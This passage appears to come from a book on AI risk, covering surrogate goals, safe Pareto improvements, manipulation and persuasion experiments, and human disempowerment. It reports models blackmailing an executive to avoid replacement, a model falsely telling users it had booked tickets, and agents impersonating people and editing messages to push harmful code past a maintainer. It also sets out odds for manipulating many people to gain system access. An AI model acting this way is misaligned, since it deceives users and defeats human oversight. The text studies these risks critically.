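Another remedy is to make threats harmless when they do happen. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that it hopes others will threaten instead of what it originally cared about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and the name to Tobias Baumann.

Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Suppose A comes to care about this as much as it cares about the hostages, and that making the sphere would cost B 5. B can now demand 45 by threatening to make one. A is as likely to pay as before, so the surrogate goal doesn't reduce extortion. But if A refuses and B carries out its threat, the result is a sphere and nobody is hurt.

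Baumann thinks a surrogate goal has an advantage over refusing to give in, because it leaves B no worse off. A policy of refusal does leave B worse off, so B may want to punish A for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on the people A cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that with a surrogate goal, A also doesn't need to estimate how the dispute would have gone otherwise. If A tried to buy B off with a fixed sum, it would have to guess how much B could have extorted.

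The surrogate has to be about as expensive for B to attack as the original. If platinum became scarce and a sphere cost B 20, B would go back to threatening people. If a sphere cost B only 1, A would face more extortion. B may also know its own costs better than A does. Baumann suggests in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that A could allow for this by making the surrogate a more attractive target, but A would then lose more to extortion.

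B also has to believe that A cares about spheres. An AI that defends people every day gives plenty of evidence that it values them. But it should ideally spend nothing on preventing spheres when nobody is making threats, because that would waste resources. B may therefore conclude that the goal is a bluff. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could make their goals open to inspection. If B remains unconvinced, it threatens people as it would have anyway.

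Surrogate goals are harder to use when several AIs care about the same people. If one AI adopts platinum spheres as its surrogate and another adopts burnt banknotes, a threat to make a sphere pressures only the first, while a threat to people still pressures both. Threats to people can also involve third parties. A government whose citizens are in danger might press the threatened AI to pay, which no government would do over a sphere. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way of matching a surrogate threat to a real one that involves a third party.

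Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that an agent would not want to keep a surrogate goal. Once A really cares about spheres, it has the same reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replied that A could commit to leaving its goals alone afterwards, though he admitted it isn't clear how.

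Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 101 scenarios where someone threatens an agent's user. In their example, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100 instead. They wanted the model to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it would to the ordinary threat.

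Telling the models to do this worked badly. Training them on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. In separate requests, the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. With this procedure, the models also behaved almost normally when money was about to burn for a reason other than a threat.

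These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment also tested only the target of the threat. The hostages' lives would depend on whether a real opponent believed in the surrogate and threatened that instead, which the experiment did not test.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties settle a dispute that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have settled it. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country has appointed a representative to decide whether to invade. If both countries invade, they fight a devastating war.

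The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, choose only whether to send a leader to claim the desert, and treat two rival claims as if they were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make it the same way. If both would have invaded, both now send leaders, and the result is a disagreement instead of a war. The countries don't have to predict what their representatives will do or agree on who deserves the oil. However, each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against the other's undefended leader.

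*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players sign a binding agreement that turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays the same. Someone who would have dared before should still dare, because the new payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing. To produce the −2, the players first write down their choices. If both write "dare", they both dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

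AIs might avoid the worst conflicts by agreeing beforehand on what they will do if negotiations fail. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, both will try to seize power without using the device. People might still do badly in the struggle, but the device would not kill them.

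An AI might demand more once failure has become less terrible, and a rival that expects this may refuse the agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants each AI to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part, which may be hard to verify. The AIs might also favour different safe improvements and have to bargain over those. A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, if it forbade its AI to change goals without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed the humans who could approve.

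A safe Pareto improvement also protects only the parties to it. If A cares about people, any harm to them makes A worse off, so an agreement that A accepts has to take that harm into account. But two AIs that gave people no weight could agree to replace a war over data centres with a contest to burn the most of the world's wheat. Both AIs would be better off than if they had fought, but people would starve.

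## Manipulation: what it is and how far it could go

An AI that pays a courier or threatens a hostage uses people without changing how they think. It could also get what it wants by influencing how people make decisions. Some kinds of influence are acceptable, and philosophers disagree about which kinds count as manipulation.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide without her realising. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to move out. He can point out that flats across the river are cheaper, or offer her £2,000 to leave. Both are persuasion, because he is open about what he wants and she can refuse. If he threatens to throw her furniture into the street, he is coercing her. She has only one acceptable option, but she understands her situation and can still think clearly about it. If he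 falsely tells her that the council has condemned the building, he is deceiving her.

He could also find out when she quarrels with her neighbours and put adverts for other flats through her door the next morning. The adverts are genuine, so he would be manipulating her without lying, and she may come to think that moving was entirely her own idea. Susser and colleagues say that manipulated people feel played, whereas coerced people feel used.

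Hidden influence doesn't cover everything that people call manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample. When a mother sighs that she will be perfectly all right on her own at Christmas, her son may know what she is doing and still buy the train ticket. Susser and colleagues could reply that he isn't being manipulated. They say much the same about someone whose friends tempt her with martinis she ought not to drink, because she knows what her friends are doing and the choice is still hers.

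Some philosophers instead propose that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants to produce an effect and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person good reasons. The mother's sigh fits this definition, and so might the output of a machine trained only to produce an effect. The definition used so far, influence that evades or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it, also covers the adverts and the sigh.

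*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a similar definition and separates two kinds of harm. The process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines a person's ability to reason, and the outcome may also be harmful. If a nurse tricks a man into taking a medicine he needs, he suffers only the first kind of harm. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation, whereas Susser and colleagues describe it as a tool that manipulators often use.

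### Applying the definitions to machines

A human manipulator usually has a purpose to hide, but a machine may not. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers four things that a definition of manipulation by machines could include, and finds problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Engineers can look for one by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then checking whether any path leads from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs or habits, to its reward. A video service that rewards its system for viewing time has such a path, since a viewer who gets hooked watches more. The danger is greater if the system plans over months, because addiction develops gradually. However, the system may never learn to exploit the incentive.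 A system without one may still copy manipulative phrases from the human writing in its training data.

*Intent* is meant to separate systematic manipulation from accidents like this. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing so would affect some objective. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious. It is hard to apply because engineers would need to know what the system predicts and what it is aiming at, and they can't simply read either from a language model's internals. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests alternatives, such as considering the intentions of the designers or users, or effects that someone should have foreseen. If foreseeable effects count, a company could be responsible for a chatbot that turns lonely people against their families, even if nobody planned it.

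*Covertness* is how unaware people are of the way a system is influencing them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of it, but their answers may be wrong, and the question itself may lead them to say yes. Even a system's designers may not understand what it is doing.

To measure *harm*, researchers would have to compare a person with how they would have turned out otherwise. If a man loses interest in football after a year of using a news app, the app may have changed him, or his team may have played badly. Many changes are also improvements, so treating every change as harm would mean counting an app as harmful for teaching him something.

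### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI is trying to get a councillor to approve a power line to its data centre. It finds an accurate, relevant report about deaths during a blackout in another town. If it sends her the report at once, it is informing her. But suppose it waits three weeks, until a power cut traps her son in a lift, and sends the report that evening, with the vote the next morning. The report is still true, but the AI has picked the moment when she is most frightened and has least time to check whether a new line would have helped.

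Both the hidden-influence definition and the broader one count this as manipulation. The manipulation would probably fail if the AI told her why the report had arrived that night. A doctor who waits for a patient to calm down before explaining an operation also chooses her moment, but she could tell the patient why she waited without defeating her purpose.

A flattering adviser is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his plan for a floating restaurant is brilliant. If it does so because it has worked out that praise will make him borrow money from the chatbot's owner, it is plainly manipulating him. But it may have no aim involving the restaurant, and praise every plan because people rewarded praise in training. Under a definition that requires the system itself to have intent, this wouldn't count as manipulation. The man may also know that it flatters everyone, in which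 case the influence isn't hidden. It still exploits his wish to be admired, and he may still lose his savings. I would call it manipulation, as the careless influence account does, but a court that required proof of intent might not agree.

An AI might also steer someone towards her own good. Susser and colleagues describe a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight, and who agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober without learning that they planned it. Susser and colleagues say that her friends have manipulated her, which is debatable because the articles gave her relevant facts. It would more clearly be manipulation if an AI spent a year choosing everything she read to get her to stop drinking, since she would have little else to judge by.

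This case matters for AIs that care about humans because, in the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, a high w makes an agent reluctant to let people come to harm but not reluctant to manipulate them. An AI with the maternal instincts that Hinton recommends might often manipulate people, the way parents manipulate toddlers.

### How a system can learn it without malice

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A rating shows whether someone liked a reply, which is not quite the same as whether the reply was good for them. If flattery gets better ratings than criticism, training will make flattery more common, though nobody asked for it and the system has no ill will toward anyone.

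The incentive can also favour treating some people differently from others. Suppose 2% of users (an invented figure) are vulnerable, meaning that they like being encouraged to do something harmful.

| | Approval from vulnerable users | Approval from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 20% | 70% |
| Harmful encouragement | 90% | 10% |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets approval in 69% of conversations, and one that encourages everyone gets it in less than 12%. But a chatbot that recognises vulnerable users, encourages only them and is honest with everyone else gets 70.4%. The policy with the highest approval therefore harms the users who are easiest to harm. The company might not notice, because 98% of conversations would be fine and average approval would rise by only 1.4 points.

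Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a real model can learn to manipulate users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. When the users wanted support for harmful habits, the model learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

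Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from what they had said about themselves, and behaved properly with the rest. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to change this behaviour. Using other models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. When the researchers let the model reason privately, it mostly produced excuses for whatever training had rewarded.

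This is good evidence that the incentive works, but weaker evidence about how common the problem is. Language models played all the users, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible, which made them easier to spot than real people might be. Williams and colleagues also admit that some of the scenarios were unrealistic.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI's own tests had not prevented the release.

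Researchers have also deliberately trained models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which reply would most change a person's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Selecting for persuasion seems to have made the models less accurate, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy.

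### What experiments on persuasion have found

The same experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use plenty of facts and evidence. Those conversations shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible.

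GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest then available would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive.

Two years ago, it was unclear whether a chatbot could persuade people better than an expert human could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant discussed a UK policy by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much the human persuaders changed participants' opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much more the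 AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The highest estimate for any individual debater was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

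The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to similar lengths and speeds, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who read more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to say their partner had made things up.

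So this may not have been ordinary rational persuasion. Nobody can check a claim every 20 seconds or so, and a persuader who relies on that is partly evading the other person's judgement, even if most of the claims are true. But the AI was giving people reasons they could dispute, and some participants may have learned a good deal.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

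Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

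The setting also favored the AI in some ways. The participants were strangers to their partners and had agreed to spend time talking. The humans had to type everything and had no prepared text to paste in. A doctor writing to her own patient, or a man arguing face to face with his brother, might do better. Nobody argued for the other side, as someone usually does in an election.

Few experiments have studied manipulation separately from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden instruction to favour one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A comparison group turned over cards that also favoured one side.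 Afterwards, everyone could act on their view, including by committing money.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by topic and country, so a test on British voters may not predict much about how Indian investors would respond. Using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful. This makes testing harder, because a company could remove every guilt trip from a model's replies and the model could still be very influential.

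### Blackmail, and a maintainer who refused

In these experiments, people told the models whom to influence. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would pressure someone on their own. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of invented firms. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

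Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail considerably but did not end it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers knew of no case of this in real use.

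Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the executive would have understood the threat and judged it best to give in. Still, the model had read his emails and found what frightened him most, and a manipulator would also begin by looking for such a fear.

A case involving real people came to light in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set AI agents a computer-security challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

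In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent pretended to be several different people and pressed the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real damage, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented success.

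This fits every definition of manipulation discussed above. The agent used false identities to look like several people who agreed, which would not have worked if the maintainer had known. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says the deception arose from the agent's attempts to complete the task. A badly written prompt had made the task seem impossible in some runs, but the deception also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed.

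AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has asked the research organisation METR to do an independent review. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, so most of what the public knows comes from AISI.

### The case for superhuman manipulation

Manipulation is a worry even with AI that falls short of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists mass manipulation among the dangers seen by experts who expect AI to replace a lot of human work but not to transform civilisation. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at manipulation, since superintelligence is defined to include social skill.

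*Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons why an AI could be more persuasive than any person. It can draft many replies and send the best one. It doesn't get tired or have to worry about its reputation. It can also adjust what it says to one person based on its conversations with everyone else.

A superintelligence might also build a detailed model of each person it was trying to influence. After reading ten years of a man's messages, it might infer that he can't bear to seem ungrateful and that he makes his worst decisions on Sunday nights. It could coordinate what he hears. If a news site, a colleague's AI assistant and a stranger on a fishing forum all mention the same rumour, he may think he has three independent sources.

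So far, there is only weak evidence that knowing someone well makes them easier to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the models personal information increased persuasion by about 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalizing increased it by more than one point. But the models had only a short statement of the person's views and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. They also had only one conversation in which to use this information. Ten years of messages might help much more, though nobody has tested this.

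### Why numbers matter

An AI that can approach many people doesn't need to be very good at manipulating any one of them. Suppose it has a 1% chance of success with each person, it needs only one success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt at manipulation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An AI that tried to persuade one employee at each of 300 companies to let it into a computer system would therefore probably get into at least one, even if 99 in 100 employees would refuse.

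The attempts may not be independent, though. If the 1% is the chance that a certain trick works on anybody, 300 attempts with the same trick still give a 1% chance of success. A clever manipulator would vary its approach, but people also warn one another. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of making someone raise an alarm that ends the campaign. If the AI approaches people one at a time, its chance of succeeding before the alarm is only one in six. It could avoid this by approaching everyone at once, before a warning could spread.

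Requiring two people to agree helps a lot if the AI has to fool them separately. The chance of fooling both is then one in 10,000, and 300 attempts on different pairs give about a 3% chance of success. But two colleagues who share an office and trust each other may not be much harder to fool than one. The agent in AISI's test tried to exploit this sort of trust in other people's approval.

### Limits on what persuasion can do

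People are hard to predict. If an AI's plan needs ten people in a row to react as expected, and each does so 90% of the time, the plan works only about 35% of the time. This is a bigger obstacle to schemes that need information to pass from person to person by a certain time than to manipulation in a conversation, where the AI can see how someone responds and change course.

People also have limited attention. The conversations that worked best in the experiments were long and full of information, and most people don't want to spend 14 minutes discussing planning law with a chatbot. An AI may also have trouble reaching people if websites and messaging services require proof that an account belongs to a human.

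People may come to distrust anything that an AI could have written. So far this hasn't protected them much, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. General distrust could also help a manipulative AI, which could more easily continue what it was doing if people stopped believing warnings about it.

Rival AI advisers may be the best protection in a multipolar world. An adviser could read the blackout report before the councillor did and tell her that the sender had held it for three weeks. It might check 37 claims as fast as another AI could make them. An AI that tried to win her over would have to persuade the adviser too, or get round it.

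But she has to trust the adviser, so it is well placed to manipulate her itself. In the negotiation experiments by Pan and colleagues described earlier, agents misled or pressured their own users in about one game in seven. Two competing advisers would be safer than one if each gained by exposing the other's tricks, as opposing barristers do in court. A second adviser would not help if both wanted the same thing from her or had agreed to take turns manipulating her.

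### A changed opinion and a controlled person

A shift of a few points in public opinion can change history without anyone losing control of their own mind. If 10 million people vote and one side leads by 51% to 49%, changing just over 100,000 votes reverses the result. An AI could do that by slightly influencing many people, most of whom would never notice. It would need to time the campaign well, since the effects measured so far mostly fade within months.

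To control a person, by contrast, the AI would have to be able to choose an action and get him to do it even when he had good reasons not to. A "wet paint" sign keeps nearly everyone off a bench, but the painter doesn't control them, because they have their own reason to stay off and would sit down if the paint were obviously dry.

None of the experiments comes close to showing control in this sense. Moving a slider in a survey has no consequences for the participant, and the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Of the people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, much higher than the 24–34% for human persuaders. But about half still did not support the policy after talking to the most persuasive system available.

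Lasting control over someone would probably take more than words. Abusive partners and cult leaders cut people off from their friends, keep them tired and take charge of their money. A superintelligence that ran someone's phone, job and bank account could do the same, and that person would have nobody else to ask whether the AI was right. Much of its power would then come from controlling the person's circumstances, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation. An AI with that much power over everyone might not need their agreement for anything, and it would then have little reason to manipulate them.

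Until then, a manipulator may need someone's cooperation only for a moment. The agent in AISI's test was trying to get one approval. Bostrom's confined superintelligence would need its handlers to let it out only once, and they could regret it the next morning without being able to undo it. Months after the conversations about Save the Children, researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much people chose to give, but the charity still had the money people gave the first time.

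## Being bypassed: when human decisions stop affecting outcomes

An AI manipulates people when it needs a particular decision from them. If it will get what it wants whatever they decide, it can bypass them without trying to change their opinions. They may not notice, because they can still vote, sign forms and attend meetings as before.

An AI has bypassed people if the outcome would have been the same had they decided otherwise. By this test, the AIs in the reservoir example bypassed the valley's residents, because the AIs would have flooded the valley whichever way the residents voted. The test applies to people as a group. A single voter almost never changes the result of an election, but the voters together do, so nobody has bypassed a voter whose candidate loses.

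### Applying the test

Suppose a hospital's AI orders supplies and a manager has to approve each order. She approves them all without reading them. If she had refused an order, the hospital would not have placed it, so by the test the AI has not bypassed her. But she would have approved a terrible order just as readily, so her judgement has no effect on what the hospital buys. She could change this by reading the orders, but if there were 4,000 in an eight-hour day, she would have only about seven seconds for each. Her veto would also have no effect if the AI could send an order she refused to a colleague who approves everything.

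Suppose a city's AI sells the city's water rights to a mining company's AI in two seconds. The council hears about it at lunchtime and objects, but the contract is binding. The AIs have bypassed the council, because nothing it decides then can change the sale. The council could have prevented the sale by forbidding its AI in advance to sell water rights, provided the AI obeyed such rules. An airbag also acts before the driver can decide anything, but it carries out decisions people made when they designed and bought the car.

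A market in which AIs trade only with other AIs might not bypass anyone, since they might trade something like computing time without affecting people. But if they bid up the price of farmland, people would have a great deal at stake and might be unable to do anything about it. Bypassing is also a matter of degree, because the effect of people's decisions depends on their share of all purchases. A boycott by every human would ruin most sellers if people made 70% of purchases, but would barely affect them if people made 0.1%.

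People who hand decisions over to an AI keep their influence if they can take those decisions back. A woman who lets an AI manage her pension makes none of the investment decisions, but she can dismiss it and choose other investments. She still has influence, though she might lose it later. If an AI manages a country's food supply for 30 years and nobody remembers how to do it, people can still switch it off, but many of them might starve. Their decision would still affect the outcome, so by the test the AI has not bypassed them. They are more like people under coercion, who have a choice but no acceptable alternative.

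### Speed

Speed can exclude people without anyone intending it. If an AI thinks 50 times faster than a person, it has time for 50 weeks of work while a committee spends one week reviewing its plan.

| What people are doing | Time it takes them | Equivalent for an AI at 50 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 8 hours | 17 days |
| Taking a weekend off | 2 days | 14 weeks |
| Reviewing a plan | 1 week | 50 weeks |
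| Holding a public consultation | 12 weeks | 11.5 years |
| Waiting for the next election | 5 years | 250 years |

Review also takes up a larger share of the total time when the work goes faster. If people need a year to design a bridge, a week of review adds about 2% to the time. An AI working 50 times faster could design the bridge in about a week, so the same review would double the time. With ten reviews, the design would take about eleven weeks, and the AI would spend ten of them waiting.

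The people in charge then have a reason to review less. They might start approving plans in batches, then approve only the general aim, and finally look only at the results. By then, objections may come too late to be much use. If the AI makes one decision every hour of its own time, and each decision builds on the last, a reviewer who takes a day to find a mistake will find 1,200 later decisions built on it. She can still order the AI to start again, but that would discard 50 days of its work.

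*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future, describes what being bypassed might be like for the staff of an AI company. At one point, the best human researchers can still contribute, and research would slow by half without human staff. But when researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. A few months later, 300,000 copies of a more capable AI researcher think about 50 times faster than humans, and "a year passes every week" among them. The staff then have about as much to do with the research as a board of directors has with the daily work of a company.

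An AI that thinks 50 times faster than humans would not get everything done 50 times faster. A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* pointed out that a superintelligent AI may have to use physical processes that take as long for it as for us. Concrete, for example, takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. *AI 2027* allows for such limits. At one stage, AIs make research on algorithms ten times faster, but overall AI progress is only about five times faster because the supply of computing power grows at its usual rate.

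AIs are therefore most likely to bypass people by acting quickly when everything happens inside computers, as with trades, contracts and cyberattacks. If AIs were building a dam, the people living below it would probably have years to object, even if the AIs signed the contracts within a second.

War is a more dangerous case because a few minutes may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that they might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that suggest they would not. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and automation might appeal to a weak state that is falling behind.

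Keeping a human in the process might not change the outcome. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives an example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a collection of fictional disasters with no single culprit. Two countries build systems to detect an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, human officers watch the systems but have public orders to retaliate if a system reports an attack, so the same malfunction starts the same war.

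The officers could have disobeyed, so their decision still mattered by the test. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But a country that relies on frightening its enemies has a reason to avoid officers like Petrov, and software that always retaliates would be even more frightening.

### Competition

A company that values human judgement could put up with the delay. Competition makes this harder, as Critch shows in a story he calls the Production Web:

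1. Companies start using software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies begin trading with one another in materials, construction and electricity. They can soon operate without anything from companies outside the group.
3. They replace their human workers, who get generous retirement packages.
4. Waiting for banks wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the money.
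5. People get a great many cheap goods. This makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing any harm.
6. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

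Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports, but others use looser rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries must relax theirs or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever removes the next slow step, whether a manager, an engineer or a bank.

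A much faster version takes about two years. Automated organisations make deals with almost every major company, give people free houses and broker a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. They then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Most people are delighted with the changes until near the end of the two years.

The process works even if no company wants to get rid of people. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One is fully automated and doubles in size every year, while the other waits for human approval and doubles every two years. After ten years the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold, so the company that waits for people makes up about 3% of their combined size.

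The result of the test also depends on whose decision is being tested. Any one board in Critch's story could make its company slow down, but the other companies would carry on and take its customers, so the industry would develop in much the same way. All the boards together could change the outcome, if they could agree. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, he will probably hurry to catch up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade him to go alone.

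Some readers of the post doubted that competition would be enough. An AI executive loyal to its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still spend the profits on whatever they wanted. It could also tell the board if things were going wrong. Keeping people alive takes so few resources that it would hardly slow a company down in the long run.

Critch agreed about the long run, but he doubted the advantage of ignoring human values would be so small early in the race. He thought a board under pressure would already have told the AI to act faster and consult the board less. He also expected AIs to be imperfectly loyal. Even if each decision has a 99.99% chance of being what the board would want, an AI that makes a million decisions will make about 100 that the board would not want.

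Critch's readers seem right that the story requires some failure of loyalty or agreement among the companies, since fast trading alone does not use up the oxygen. But the failures could be small, and no AI has to be hostile to people.

People might also lose business because AIs prefer offers written by AIs. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues reported an experiment in which language models chose between products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by models. The models tended to favour the items that models had described. If companies let such models choose their suppliers, a carpenter who writes his own advertisements might lose work to one who has a model write them. The experiment doesn't show that human decisions have stopped mattering, because the carpenter could use a model too, and a person could tell the buyer's model to ignore the style. It also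 doesn't show that the models recognised one another or meant to exclude anyone.

### Lost dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the explicit influence people have over institutions, through actions such as voting and boycotts, from the implicit influence they have because economies and states can't function without them. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most firms have to hire people and sell them things they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than elections to keep institutions useful to people, and that we rarely notice it because we have never lived without it.

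AI could end this dependence without any AI trying to seize power. For a state, it might happen like this:

1. AIs become cheaper and better than human workers, so firms replace their staff. The government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI.
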